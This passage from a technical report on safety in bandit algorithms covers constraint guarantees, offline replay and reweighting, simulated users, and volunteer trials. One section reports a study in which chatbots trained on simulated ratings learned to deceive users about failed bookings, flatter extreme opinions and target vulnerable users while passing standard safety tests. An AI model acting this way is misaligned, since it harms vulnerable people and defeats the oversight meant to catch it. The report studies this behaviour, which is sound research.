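| 150 | 20.9% | 46.5% |
| 300 | 29.3% | 53.7% |

The infection rate isn't proportional to the dose, since it is 16% at zero. Under the paper's limit of 21%, 25 mg is unsafe, while 75 mg and 150 mg are safe. This may be chance, because such trials assign only a modest number of patients to each dose. But if the rates are accurate, an algorithm that treats every smaller dose as safer would wrongly give patients 25 mg.

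### What weaker guarantees allow in a bad round

When actions have no known structure, every remaining kind of guarantee lets the app send type E at least occasionally, but how often varies greatly. The differences are clearest in the hardest case from the previous section, where people engage with type E 75% of the time and with type A 70%, so reward alone favours the unsafe message.

A 2% cap on the overall reaction rate allows 20,000 sends of type E, as the first section showed. Chen and colleagues point out that a 2021 method by Pacchiano and others has a similar weakness, although its limit applies in every round. In each round, the method assigns a probability to each action and draws one at random, and the limit applies to the expected harm of that draw. If the app sends type E with probability 1/7 and type A otherwise, the expected reaction rate is exactly 2% in every round, but about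 one send in seven is still type E.

*Conservative bandit* algorithms use a different running total. They require that cumulative reward never falls below a fixed share, say 90%, of what a familiar baseline action would have produced. If the baseline is type A, the app must average at least 63 engagements per 100 messages. Good earlier results can offset a later bad stretch. After sending someone type A 100 times, with about 70 engagements, the app can send 11 messages in a row that nobody would engage with and still meet the requirement.

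If the baseline requirement applies in every round, the learner can no longer use credit from earlier rounds. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Afsharrad, Moradipari and Lall, 2025) studies this requirement for a network of cooperating learners. Its motivating example is recommender systems, whose operators may want to avoid recommendations that users would extremely dislike in any single round. In the message app, every message would need an expected engagement rate of at least 63%. A message type E that engages 75% of people would easily meet this requirement even if it caused harm, because the requirement covers only reward.

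Their requirement also applies to the average over all the learners, which all take the same action. Suppose each of ten learners serves one person. If nine people engage with a message 70% of the time and the tenth never does, the average is 63% and the message is permissible.

A limit over a *sliding window* is stricter than a limit on the running total but looser than a limit in every round. Suppose the operators apply the 2% limit to each person separately. Over all 140 messages, the limit allows 2.8 expected reactions. If the other messages cause reactions in 1% of sends, 20 of the 140 can be of type E, and the app could send all 20 within ten days. If the limit instead applies to every seven-day period, it allows 0.28 expected reactions per 14 messages, so at most two of them can be of type E. The window prevents harm from being concentrated in one week, but it still permits type E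 regularly.

All of these limits concern expected harm. Dragazis and Pacchiano's stricter condition limits the toxicity that actually occurs, but if δ is 0.05, it still allows up to seven breaches in 140 doses on average.

### Penalties and tests that remove unsafe actions

Chen and colleagues propose counting every violation as a loss that reward cannot offset. In each round, their version of regret is either the shortfall in reward compared with the best safe action or the harm above the limit, whichever is larger. Sending type E adds 0.06 to the regret each time, because its 8% rate is six percentage points over the limit, and its extra engagement does not reduce that amount.

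Their algorithm is optimistic about both reward and harm. For each action, it computes the lowest rate of harm consistent with the data and rules the action out only if that rate exceeds the limit. It therefore tries every action at least once, whereas Safe-LUCB uses an action only after there is evidence that it is safe. Among the actions that might be safe, their algorithm picks the one with the highest upper bound on reward.

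Chen and colleagues prove that the number of unsafe tries grows only with ln T. For a version of type E that earns more than the best safe type, the main term is

ln T / KL(0.08, 0.02),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the previous section, applied here to the rate of harm and the limit. Its value is 0.0528, so the main term is about 225 sends. The algorithm's bounds are slightly wider than the main term implies, which would bring the number closer to 365.

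The shorter paper also proves a lower bound like Lai and Robbins's, extended to cover rates of harm. Here that bound is also about 225 sends.

These results apply to long runs. For the arthritis drug with a limit of 21%, the main term of the bound on the number of unsafe doses is about 81 ln T, where T is the number of patients. For 10,000 patients this is about 750, and simulated trials stayed well below it. For 200 patients it is about 430, more than the number of patients, so it provides no guarantee for a trial of that size.

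Castellano and colleagues keep expected exposure finite by giving each action a running score, based on a sequential test from the 1940s. Suppose the test compares the 2% limit with a clearly safe rate of 1%. Every reaction then adds ln 2, or 0.69, to a type's score, and every send without a reaction subtracts 0.01. When the score reaches ln 20, or about 3, the app drops the type permanently. A type with a true rate of 1% or less has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching that score.

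Type E's score rises by 0.046 per send on average, so the app drops it after about 65 to 80 sends and five or six reactions. *Learning to be safe, in finite time* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020), an earlier version of the work, shows how the number of sends needed depends on an action's true risk. By its formula, a type just above the limit takes roughly 770 sends to detect. The test gives no guarantee either way for types with rates between 1% and 2%.

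The test can stop after a finite number of tries because it has a fixed chance of permanently dropping a safe action. If it wrongly drops type A, the app falls back on types that engage people 60% of the time and loses about 14,000 engagements over the ten weeks. Chen and colleagues' algorithm can always retry an action, so its number of unsafe tries keeps growing, though slowly.

For a type E that engages 75% of people, the rules compare as follows over the app's 140,000 messages:

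| Rule | Sends of type E | Adverse reactions from them |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | about 137,000 | about 11,000 |
| 2% cap on the total, or on each random draw | up to 20,000 | up to 1,600 |
| Chen and colleagues' penalty | about 225 to 365 | about 18 to 29 |
| Castellano and colleagues' test | about 65 to 80 | 5 or 6 |
| Dropping a type at its first reaction | 12 or 13 | 1 |

The last rule would also eventually drop every safe type, since each causes a reaction in 1% of sends. None of the rules makes the unsafe message, type E, milder for the people who receive it early on.

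### Handing uncertain cases to a human

A human may be able to recognise type E from its wording, without any data. *MixUCB* (Su, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) proposes an algorithm that lets an expert choose when its reward estimate is too uncertain. In each round, the algorithm finds the action with the highest upper bound on reward and computes the gap between that bound and the lowest reward the data allow for the same action. If the gap is at least a threshold Δ, the expert chooses the action. Otherwise the algorithm does.

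As long as the bounds are valid, any action the algorithm takes on its own is less than Δ worse than the best action. The algorithm chooses the action with the highest upper bound, so that bound is at least as high as the best action's true reward. The chosen action's true reward is less than Δ below that bound, so it is also less than Δ below the best action's true reward.

Su and colleagues call these actions safe, but the guarantee covers only lost reward. Once the algorithm has enough data to estimate with confidence that type E engages 75% of people, it will send type E without asking anyone. To protect users from distress, it would also need bounds on harm, and it would have to ask whenever those bounds left an action's safety in doubt.

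Asking can also take a lot of human time. The proven limit on the number of questions is proportional to 1/Δ², so halving the threshold Δ quadruples it. The limit also grows with the number of features in the reward model and, slowly, with T. With five features and the formula's unspecified constant set to 1, a threshold of 0.5 gives a limit of about 12,000 questions over the app's 140,000 decisions. A threshold of 0.1 gives nearly 300,000, which is more than the number of decisions and so doesn't restrict the questions. In Su and colleagues' experiments with synthetic data and a threshold of 0.75, the algorithm stopped asking within about 100 rounds.

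The guarantee for actions the algorithm takes alone does not cover the expert's choices. Su and colleagues model an expert who picks better actions more often but not always. Under the setting in their synthetic tests, an expert who judged the five message types by engagement would choose almost at random and pick type E 22% of the time. In those tests, two of the three versions of MixUCB earned less total reward than a bandit that never asked the expert, because the simulated expert often chose badly. A real expert who cares about distress could do much better than this model, though that would depend on the expert rather than the algorithm.

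### The failure probability across many people

A per-round guarantee holds only with probability 1 − δ. In Safe-LUCB, δ bounds the chance that the confidence set leaves out the true value of μ at any point. A δ of 0.05 therefore means that the algorithm works from a false range at some point for up to 5% of patients, not that 5% of doses are unsafe. If the range is too low, a patient may receive many unsafe doses in a row, whereas a range that is too high only gives the patient a lower dose than they could have had.

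If 1,000 people each have a separate learner, δ = 0.05 allows the guarantee to fail for up to 50 of them on average. If the operators want at most a 5% chance that it fails for anyone, they can set each learner's failure probability to 0.05/1,000, or 0.00005. Afsharrad and colleagues similarly divide δ by twice the number of learners in their network.

The width of a simple confidence bound is proportional to √(ln(1/δ)), so this makes the bounds about 1.8 times as wide:

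√(ln 20,000 / ln 20) = √(9.90/3.00) ≈ 1.8.

In the dose example, the range for μ widens from between 0.8 and 1.2 to between 0.64 and 1.36, and the highest permitted dose falls from 0.417 to 0.37. Restoring the original width takes 3.3 times as much data from each person. The zero-reaction test for a message type would need about 490 sends per person instead of 149. Safe-LUCB's own bounds widen less because their formula already accounts for the need to hold in every round. After 140 rounds, with typical settings, the main term grows by a factor of about 1.4.

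A pooled learner has one confidence set, so its δ covers everyone at once. With δ = 0.05, there is up to a 5% chance that the guarantee fails for all 1,000 people together. The average number of people affected is again up to 50, but the same mistake would affect them all. The guarantee also concerns a response that everyone is assumed to share, so it offers little assurance for a person who is much more sensitive than the rest.

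### If a person's response changes

All of these calculations assume that an action's average effect on a person stays the same. Safe-LUCB has one fixed μ, and Chen and colleagues assume that each result is independent of what happened before. If a person's response changes, old data can make an unsafe action look safe.

Suppose a patient's sensitivity is 1 for the first 100 doses and then rises to 1.5, perhaps because their kidneys are working less well. A dose of 0.417 now causes an average side effect of 0.63, which is above the limit of 0.5. After ten more doses of the same size, the estimated sensitivity from all 110 results is still only about 1.05. As data come in, the confidence set keeps shrinking around a value that is no longer correct, and the algorithm may even raise the dose.

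StageOpt has a stronger form of the same problem. Its confidence intervals can narrow but never widen, because it keeps only the values that lie inside every earlier interval. A setting that enters the safe region therefore stays there, even if the patient later finds it painful.

Castellano and colleagues' test also takes longer to drop a message type with a good record. Suppose a type causes reactions in 1% of sends until people tire of it and the rate jumps to 8%. If the jump comes at the start, the app drops the type after about 65 sends. If it comes after 1,000 sends, the type's score has already fallen to about −3, and reaching the threshold takes about 130 more sends. After 10,000 sends, it takes about 740 more, which would cause roughly 60 reactions.

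The algorithm can discard old results, but this widens the bounds, and one person's 140 messages are too few to discard many. Discarding them also helps only after the change has begun to show in the data. To keep a guarantee in every round, the operators need to know how fast a response can change. If μ can rise by at most 0.01 a day, a range of 0.8 to 1.2 that was correct 30 days ago now extends up to 1.5. The highest permitted dose then falls from 0.417 to 0.333, and it has to keep falling without new measurements. This limit on the daily change has to come from knowledge about patients, because past results cannot rule out a sudden change tomorrow.

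## Offline benchmarks and simulated users: what they leave out

Researchers usually test a bandit algorithm *offline* before it runs on anyone, using existing data or a computer model of the people. Existing data show only how people responded to the actions they received, but a new algorithm will often choose different actions. Every offline method has to work around this gap, and how it does so affects what the test can reveal about harm.

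### Labelled datasets as bandit problems

A labelled dataset pairs each case with its correct label, such as a photograph with the name of the animal in it. A researcher can turn the dataset into a bandit problem by treating each possible label as an action. The algorithm sees the photograph, picks a label and receives a reward of 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong. After a wrong guess, the researcher keeps the correct label hidden, as it would be in live use.

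Bastani and colleagues used this method in their warfarin test. The method is convenient because the researcher knows the outcome of every action in every case and can score any algorithm exactly.

The warfarin benchmark scores each dose only as right or wrong. Too much warfarin can cause bleeding and too little can allow a clot, yet both errors score 0. Each patient also appears only once, and the correct dose doesn't depend on what the algorithm did earlier, so the data can't show patients tiring of an action or leaving because of it. A researcher could add a harm score for each action, but would have to find or invent the numbers.

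### Replaying a log

A log from a live system contains real responses, but if a person received type B at noon, it doesn't record how they would have responded to type A. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) address this in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* with a method called *replay*, which requires a log in which the system chose actions at random. The researcher goes through the log in order and runs the new algorithm on each case. If its choice matches the logged action, the algorithm receives the logged outcome and learns from it. Otherwise the researcher discards the round without updating the algorithm.

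If the log was uniformly random over K actions, each round matches with probability 1/K, whichever action the algorithm picks, so the kept rounds are a fair sample. Li and colleagues prove that the average reward over these rounds is an unbiased estimate of the algorithm's average reward in live use, provided that the rounds are independent. A test of T rounds needs a log of KT rounds on average. In the message app, a log of 140,000 random sends over five types leaves about 28,000 rounds.

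Replay was tested on Yahoo's front page, where a system chose which news article to feature. The main log held about 40 million events from ten days in 2009, with about 20 articles available at a time. The click rates from replay were very close to those of a system serving other visitors live over the same days. Further tests compared learning algorithms over 16 days in 2009 and 18 days in 2010. Editorial rules missing from the log shifted the live click rates, but by a similar factor for each algorithm, so replay preserved their relative performance.

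This is good evidence that replay can predict clicks on news. It comes from a log of the same site in the same period, with millions of visits.

Collecting such a log can harm people, though replaying it causes no further harm. As in the earlier calculation, sending the message app's five types equally often causes about 2,240 adverse reactions to type E. Li and colleagues acknowledge that uniform randomisation may be unrealistic in "risk-sensitive applications". Replay can also use logs with unequal probabilities, but it then discards even more data.

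### What happens to a person's history

Replay joins the kept rounds into one history, although they come from different people and days. In the message app, it keeps about 28 of the 140 messages each person received. Two consecutive messages in the algorithm's record of a person may have had several others between them, which affected the person but are missing from the record.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that type E causes a reaction in 8% of sends when the person's previous message was of another type, and in 20% when it was also type E. In the random log, the previous message was type E one time in five, so the average rate is

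0.8 × 8% + 0.2 × 20% = 10.4%.

A researcher who replays an app that sends only type E messages will get this figure. If the app went live, nearly every message would follow another type E message, and the rate would be about 20%.

The researcher could correct for one previous message by using only the rounds where type E followed type E, about one round in 25, but longer histories soon become too rare to find. The chance that a person in the random log received type E for all 14 messages of a particular week is 1 in 5¹⁴, or about one in six billion. Even ten in a row would probably not occur anywhere in the log of 1,000 people.

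Li and colleagues met a mild form of this problem. Visitors to the live system often saw the same leading article repeatedly, while visitors in the random group saw a changing selection. People are probably less likely to click on an article the more often they see it, so Li and colleagues made the groups comparable by counting consecutive views of one article by one user as a single visit. This is reasonable for estimating an article's appeal. But the operators of an app that sends people messages for ten weeks also need to measure how responses change with repetition, and the same adjustment would remove some of that information.

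Discarding rounds also distorts time. *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques* (2014) calls this "time acceleration". A news story stays active for a few hours to two days, and its click rate falls steadily. An algorithm that receives only a fraction of the rounds has much less data to detect the decline. The paper suggests that this is why a fairly simple algorithm that ignored all user information won a competition scored by replay. In the message app, a live algorithm would get 28 results from each person in two weeks, while a replayed one would get five or six.

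Replay also misses users the algorithm would have driven away, because the people in the log stayed or left in response to the messages they actually received. Even if sending type E every day would have driven away half of the algorithm's users within a week, replay would still test it on people who received type E once in five messages and stayed.

### Reweighting a log

*Off-policy evaluation* is the general name for estimating how a new policy would perform from data logged under an old one. Replay is one way of doing it. Another, *inverse-propensity weighting*, keeps every round but counts some more heavily than others. The estimate is

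V = (1/n) × Σ [π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / p(aᵢ | xᵢ)] × yᵢ.

Here n is the number of logged decisions, xᵢ is the context of decision i, and aᵢ is the action the old system took. The old system chose that action with probability p, and the new policy would choose it with probability π. The outcome yᵢ can be a reward or a harm. If the new policy would be five times as likely as the old system to choose aᵢ, yᵢ counts five times.

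Suppose a log of 10,000 decisions contains type E in 1% of them and splits the rest evenly over types A to D. The operators want to know how much harm a new policy would do if it sent type E half of the time and type A the other half. The log has about 100 sends of type E, with about 8 reactions, and each of these sends has a weight of 0.5/0.01 = 50. It has about 2,475 sends of type A, with about 25 reactions, each with a weight of about 2. The estimate is

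(8 × 50 + 25 × 2) / 10,000 = 4.5%,

which is correct, since half of 8% plus half of 1% is 4.5%.

The calculation depends almost entirely on those 8 reactions. With 5 reactions to type E the estimate would be 3%, and with 11 it would be 6%. Chance alone often produces differences of this size. Eight reactions in 100 sends are compatible with a true rate from about 3.5% to 15%. The data are even less useful for estimating the risk of a rare injury. If the risk is 0.1% per send, there is a 90% chance that 100 sends include no injury.

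If the old system never sent type E, its probability p is zero and the log contains no information about type E's harm. A program may still return an estimate. With a log split evenly over types A to D, the formula adds up the reactions to type A but has no type E rows to include. The resulting estimate is 0.5%, well inside the 2% limit, for a policy whose true rate is 4.5%. Averaging the weights reveals the mistake, because the average should be about 1 and here it is 0.5.

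The same gap exists if nobody recorded harm. The Yahoo log contained only visits and clicks on the featured story, so reweighting the clicks cannot show whether a story distressed its readers. Someone who deletes the message app after an upsetting message might appear in its log only as a person who stopped tapping.

Like replay, inverse-propensity weighting fails to account for a person's history when it is applied one decision at a time. In the example of repeated type E messages, it also gives 10.4% instead of 20%. A researcher can in principle weight whole sequences by multiplying the ratios for all of a person's messages. But for a policy that always sends type E, anyone who ever received another type gets a weight of zero, and after a week of messages that is usually everyone.

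### Whether offline rankings agree with better tests

Offline results would still be useful for choosing between designs if they ranked the designs correctly. Recent evidence on whether they do is mixed. Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, ran a large live experiment on the online shop OTTO that gave different groups of customers recommendations with different offline scores. Some of the offline measures tracked live click rates, purchases after a click and units sold, but the operators had to run a live experiment to find out which ones.

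*On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand, 2026) compared the usual offline test with a more complete one. The usual test hides some of each user's recorded choices and checks whether a recommender can predict them, but it has no information about items the user never saw. The more complete test used two datasets in which people had responded to many more items than usual. In one, 51 users of the film site MovieLens had judged a large pool of films, and in the other, 1,411 users of the video platform Kuaishou had seen nearly all of 3,327 short videos.

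Kendall's τ measures how well the usual test's ranking of recommenders agrees with the ranking from the more complete test. It is 1 if the two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. For the task of putting very interesting films in a top ten, the best version of the usual test reached a τ of 0.29, which means it put about 65% of pairs of recommenders in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. That version ranked the best recommender in the more complete test 40th. On the Kuaishou data, τ was negative for every version tried, from −0.17 to −0.59, so the usual test tended to rank the worse recommender higher.

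The reversal may partly come from how they treated the Kuaishou data, for example by using the share of a video that a person watched as if it were a rating. The more complete tests were not live deployments either. Still, offline rankings need checking before anyone relies on them, since the ranking on one dataset could be nearly reversed. Both studies measured preferences or sales, and neither tested whether an offline estimate of harm matched the harm in live use. Harm is likely to be harder to estimate because harmful events are rarer and often go unrecorded.

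### Simulated patients

A simulator avoids the gaps in a log by generating a response to whatever the algorithm does. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010) warns that building the simulator introduces bias and makes the results hard to trust. The paper also describes replay, which tests an algorithm on a log of randomly chosen actions, but for risky treatments such a log may not exist, and creating one could be unethical.

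In *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters*, Dastin-van Rijn and Widge (2025) used simulated patients to test algorithms that tune electrical brain stimulation. *Bayesian optimisation* fits a Gaussian process, the statistical model StageOpt also uses, to the results so far and then picks the next setting to try. Most earlier tests of it came from fields such as robotics, where measurements are much less noisy than those of mood, memory or reaction time.

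Across 42 published results on brain stimulation and drugs, the mean effect was a *Cohen's d* of 0.42, and roughly a third of the results were below 0.2. Cohen's d is the average change divided by the standard deviation of single measurements. The collection included only statistically significant results, so typical effects are probably smaller.

Each simulated patient had a response surface, which gave the true benefit of every combination of current strength and pulse length, and a safety boundary, beyond which stimulation was too strong. The simulation included 20 surfaces for each of six effect sizes, from 0.1 to 0.6, and each algorithm had eight sessions of 150 trials. The score was the true benefit of the setting the algorithm finally recommended, as a share of the best possible benefit.

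All five standard versions scored above 80% when the effect size was greater than 0.3. At 0.2 the best version scored 70%. At 0.1 the best scored 22%, and only two of the five beat choosing settings at random.

Noise is one reason small effects are hard to detect. A researcher who compares averages by the usual statistical standards needs about 1,570 trials of each setting to distinguish an effect of 0.1 from no effect. The algorithms had 1,200 trials in total. They could do better than a simple comparison by assuming that similar settings have similar effects, but the standard versions wasted many trials at the edges of the permitted range. A setting at the edge has tested neighbours on only one side, so its estimate stays more uncertain than that of a setting in the middle, and the algorithms test it more often. In a patient, many of these trials would have been useless because the dose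 was close to zero, or would have caused aversive effects.

To fix this, the researchers changed the statistical model to treat the edges of the map of settings as already known to give no benefit. They also stretched the map so that the safety boundary became one of its edges. With these changes, the best version scored 70% at an effect size of 0.1, up from 22%.

The simulation gives little evidence of how often these algorithms would overstimulate a patient, because the optimiser received the true safety boundary from the start and was not allowed to cross it. Dastin-van Rijn and Widge note that doctors know such limits in advance for some applications, and that other methods exist for discovering them. But they say that sensitivity differs between patients, and a doctor who guesses the boundary wrongly could give the repaired algorithm an unsafe range.

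The simulated patients also suited the repair, because their benefit was designed to fall to zero at the safety boundary and an algorithm lost no benefit by avoiding it. But in the dose example for Safe-LUCB, the best dose lay exactly on the limit. Dastin-van Rijn and Widge acknowledge that their method could not find such an optimum. The simulated patients' responses also stayed the same through all 1,200 trials, whereas a real patient's may change.

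### Simulated users who reward harm

Language models can also simulate users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users to see whether the chatbots would learn harmful ways of earning approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. A second language model read each conversation and rated the replies as a user might. The researchers then trained the chatbot to make highly rated replies more likely, and repeated the cycle several times.

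The conversations covered personal problems, travel bookings, risky decisions and politics. In two of these settings, the chatbot gave one reply and received one rating, so the task was a contextual bandit problem with text as the action. The simulated users were open to influence. Some, for example, gave good ratings to a chatbot that approved of a harmful choice they wanted to make. Within a few cycles, the chatbots learned to encourage such choices, conceal failed bookings and agree with extreme opinions.

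The researchers then made only 2% of the users vulnerable in this way in the conversations about personal problems. The other 98% rated responsible advice higher. The chatbot learned to recognise the vulnerable users from hints in their background and to treat them harmfully, while behaving properly with nearly everyone else.

An average can easily hide this pattern. Similarly, a cap on the message app's overall reaction rate would let the app send type E to the same 142 people for ten weeks.

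Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. They first mixed examples of safe behaviour into the training data. This improved the chatbots' scores on standard safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the personal conversations, even when such examples made up 75% of the data. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, though no version of the filter was best in every setting. In the booking task, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to discourage users from booking, which is harder to detect.

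Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often missed the problem. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained chatbot scored the same as the original model. The tests contained few of the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour. Even a random sample of 100 users from the training population would have about a 13% chance of including no vulnerable users.

The study shows that a reward signal like this can produce targeted harm that some plausible safeguards can miss, but it doesn't show how common such harm is in real use. Williams and colleagues chose the 2% figure, wrote the instructions that made the simulated users vulnerable and decided what those users would reward. They ran no experiments with real users, which they say would be costly and could raise ethical problems. They argue that the result matters as long as a small minority of people give feedback in this way. That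 is plausible, and in 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update because it was too flattering. To estimate how common the harm is, researchers would need to know how many real users have such vulnerabilities, how often they reveal them and how they rate the replies.

### How closely simulated users resemble people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulated users with 451 people. All played customers seeking help with a flight or an order from the same automated agent. The researchers combined six measures of behaviour, task success and ratings into a score out of 100. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

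The simulators were too cooperative. They gave complete information early, showed little real uncertainty and rarely objected when the agent made a mistake. As a result, the agent succeeded more often with the simulators than with people, and the simulators rated it more favourably. Outside OpenAI's GPT series, more capable language models were not reliably more realistic users. These errors are a particular problem in a safety test because frustration and complaints are often the first signs that something is wrong. The human participants were also acting out assigned tasks, so real customers with money at stake might differ even more from the simulators.

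*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) likewise found a large gap between real users and 24 simulators on writing and coding tasks. The simulators missed some common human behaviours and produced others that people do not show.

Data from real users can make simulators more useful for training. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained assistants against different simulators and had 283 people judge them. One simulator was a language model instructed to act as a user. The assistant trained with it earned higher rewards from the simulator, but people preferred it to the untrained version only 51% of the time, no better than chance. When the researchers first fitted the simulator to real users' messages, the figure rose to 58%. They measured which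 assistant people preferred, so the result does not show that a fitted simulator would reproduce rare harms or the effects of weeks of use.

### What offline tests can rule out

The main argument for offline testing is that no one receives a message or an electric current while it runs. *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025) describes normal practice as a funnel in which offline estimates eliminate most candidates and only a few go on to a live test. Live tests can take weeks, need millions of users to detect small effects, and give some of those users a worse service. Removing bad designs offline therefore protects people, even if it doesn't prove that the remaining designs are good.

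In Dastin-van Rijn and Widge's simulations, the standard methods failed at small effect sizes even though they were given the safety boundary and 1,200 trials with a patient who never changed. This is strong evidence against those methods, because there is little reason to expect better results in a clinic without these advantages. The repaired method succeeded under the same conditions, but the simulations don't show how it would perform without them.

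Logged data can also make live testing more efficient. *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) calls a live comparison between randomly assigned groups the "gold standard", but shows that off-policy methods can get more information from it when the policies being compared are similar. Fewer people may then have to receive the worse policy.

Simulators can include effects that replay removes. The message app's operators could make simulated users react to type E more often with repetition, let distressed users leave, or make 20 of the 1,000 users much more sensitive than the rest. They would have to guess the sizes of these effects, so they should try a wide range. They can reject an algorithm that breaks the 2% limit throughout that range. If another algorithm stays within the limit only when repetition raises the reaction rate by less than, for example,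 three percentage points, that increase is the first thing to measure in a small study with volunteers.

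## Studies with volunteers and patients

The designer of a simulator chooses how quickly its simulated people tire of a message. Experiments on people are needed to measure how quickly this really happens, and to check whether a cautious algorithm is cautious enough for a real patient. Most such experiments have involved few people, close supervision or both.

### The same comics in two orders

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, used comics to test the usual assumption that a person's average response to an action stays the same. They paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small tasks, to read 50 comics each and rate them from 1 to 9. The comics came from five series, each in a different genre (family, office, gags, conservative politics and liberal politics). Each genre was a bandit arm, and the rating was the reward.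 The session took less than half an hour. The researchers analysed data from 316 of the 360 people who finished it, leaving out those who failed an attention check.

The test of fixed responses used 78 of these people. Forty cycled through the genres ten times, reading one comic from each genre per cycle. The other 38 read all ten comics from one genre before starting the next. Both groups read the same 50 comics, so if ratings depended only on the comic, each genre would get about the same average rating in both groups.

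The table shows how many points higher the average rating was when the genres were mixed. A negative number means that people preferred to read one genre at a time.

| Genre | All readers | Daily comic readers | Less frequent readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 0.29 | −0.39 | 0.78 |
| Gags | 0.13 | −0.56 | 0.64 |
| Office | 0.05 | −0.65 | 0.55 |
| Conservative politics | 0.45 | −0.69 | 1.27 |
| Liberal politics | 0.57 | −0.66 | 1.48 |

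Among all readers, the differences for family comics and the two political genres are statistically significant at the lenient 0.1 level that Liu and colleagues used after correcting for testing five genres. Only the two political genres would be significant at the more usual 0.05.

A difference of 0.57 on a 9-point scale is small, but it could matter near a safety limit. For the patient in the earlier example, whose comfort must stay at 4 or above, the same drop would make a setting rated 4.4 unsafe.

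Order had opposite effects on daily readers and less frequent readers in every genre. For office comics the two effects nearly cancelled, so a pooled learner using only the overall average would treat order as irrelevant for all readers.

The evidence for an order effect is stronger for the less frequent readers. There were only 33 daily readers, 17 in one group and 16 in the other, and the gap between the groups was similar in every genre and fairly steady throughout the session. The same pattern could appear if one group happened to include a few more generous raters. Among the 45 less frequent readers, the gap grew during the session, which generous raters alone would not explain. The study's confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because their calculation assumes that one person's ten ratings of a genre are independent.

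The experiment cannot separate tiring of a genre from tiring of comics in general, because someone who read one genre at a time reached the last genre after 40 other comics. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely read 50 comics in one sitting and that boredom may have affected the ratings.

### Total reward and satisfaction afterwards

Another 164 people read comics chosen by one of four bandit algorithms, which learned only from that reader's ratings, and 74 chose the genre of each comic themselves. Afterwards, everyone said whether the comics they had read captured their preferences well.

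| How the comics were chosen | Average total rating | Felt their preferences were captured |
|---|---|---|
| Explore briefly, then commit to one genre | 324 | 77% |
| Upper confidence bound | 324 | 75% |
| Reader's own choice | 319 | 81% |
| Genres in rotation | 317 | 78% |
| Thompson sampling | 312 | 73% |
| ε-greedy | 308 | 80% |
| One genre at a time | 302 | 63% |

The ε-greedy algorithm had the lowest total rating of the four but the highest share of satisfied readers. This is weak evidence, since the groups were small and the shares were close, at 33 of 41 people (80%) and 30 of 39 (77%). Liu and colleagues call these results exploratory. Still, they are a reason to measure satisfaction separately instead of assuming that a higher reward means more satisfied readers.

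Learning from one person's ratings also brought little benefit. The best algorithm's total was about 2.5% higher than a fixed rotation's, and two of the four algorithms did worse than the rotation. This fits the earlier calculation that 140 messages are too few for an algorithm to learn much about one person.

The readers remembered which comics they had read better than how they had rated them, which suggests that operators should ask about harm promptly. In most groups, people correctly recognised whether they had read a comic about 90% of the time. When asked whether they had given a comic at least 5 points, they were right only about 70% of the time. Guessing would be right about half the time if the answers were evenly split. If people remember distress equally poorly, a questionnaire at the end of a ten-week trial would miss some of it.

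### Whether messages wear out

People's responses in a half-hour session are a poor predictor of their responses to ten weeks of messages. Researchers can measure change over weeks with a *micro-randomised trial*, which randomises each person's treatment at every decision point.

HeartSteps, an app that encourages inactive adults to walk, is a well-known example. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* describes its first trial, which followed 37 adults for 42 days. Up to five times a day, at times the participants had chosen, the app randomized whether to send an activity suggestion. It sent nothing if the sensors showed that the person was already walking. According to *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)*, some suggestions proposed a walk of about ten minutes and others a break from sitting.

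Randomisation matters because people's activity can change for many reasons. The first version of the app also let people monitor their own activity. *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health*, the protocol for a successor trial, describes an always-available dashboard and a wristband that displays fireworks when the wearer reaches a daily goal. If people walk less in week six, they may be tired of the suggestions, or the wristband may have lost its novelty. Researchers can separate these explanations by comparing the steps people take after a suggestion with those they take when the app randomly sent nothing. If the difference shrinks from week to week, the suggestions are losing their effect.

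A trial of this size can detect only large changes. With 37 people and 35 decision points a week, there are at most 1,295 decisions each week. Suppose the app sends a suggestion half of the time, and people go for a walk after 20% of the decision points with a suggestion and 10% of those without one. The difference of 10 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 4 points. The researchers would notice if the effect almost disappeared by the last week, but they could easily miss a fall from 10 points to 7. For a single person, the weekly margin of error would be about 23 points, which is too large to be useful.

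Changes in harm are harder to detect. If the rate of adverse reactions doubled from 1% to 2%, researchers would record about 6 reactions in an early week and 13 in a late one. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in seven. Researchers would also have to send the message app's type E to volunteers repeatedly to find out whether repetition makes it more harmful.

Analysts sometimes exclude the people who matter most for a study of harm. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* reanalysed data from the first HeartSteps trial after removing everyone who had never interacted with the app, which left 27 of the 37 participants. *A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior* selected ten participants from HeartSteps II, the year-long successor trial, partly because less than 40% of their data was missing. Both choices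 make sense for modelling behaviour statistically. But a person who ignores the app or stops wearing the tracker may do so because the messages are unwelcome, and these analyses would exclude many such people.

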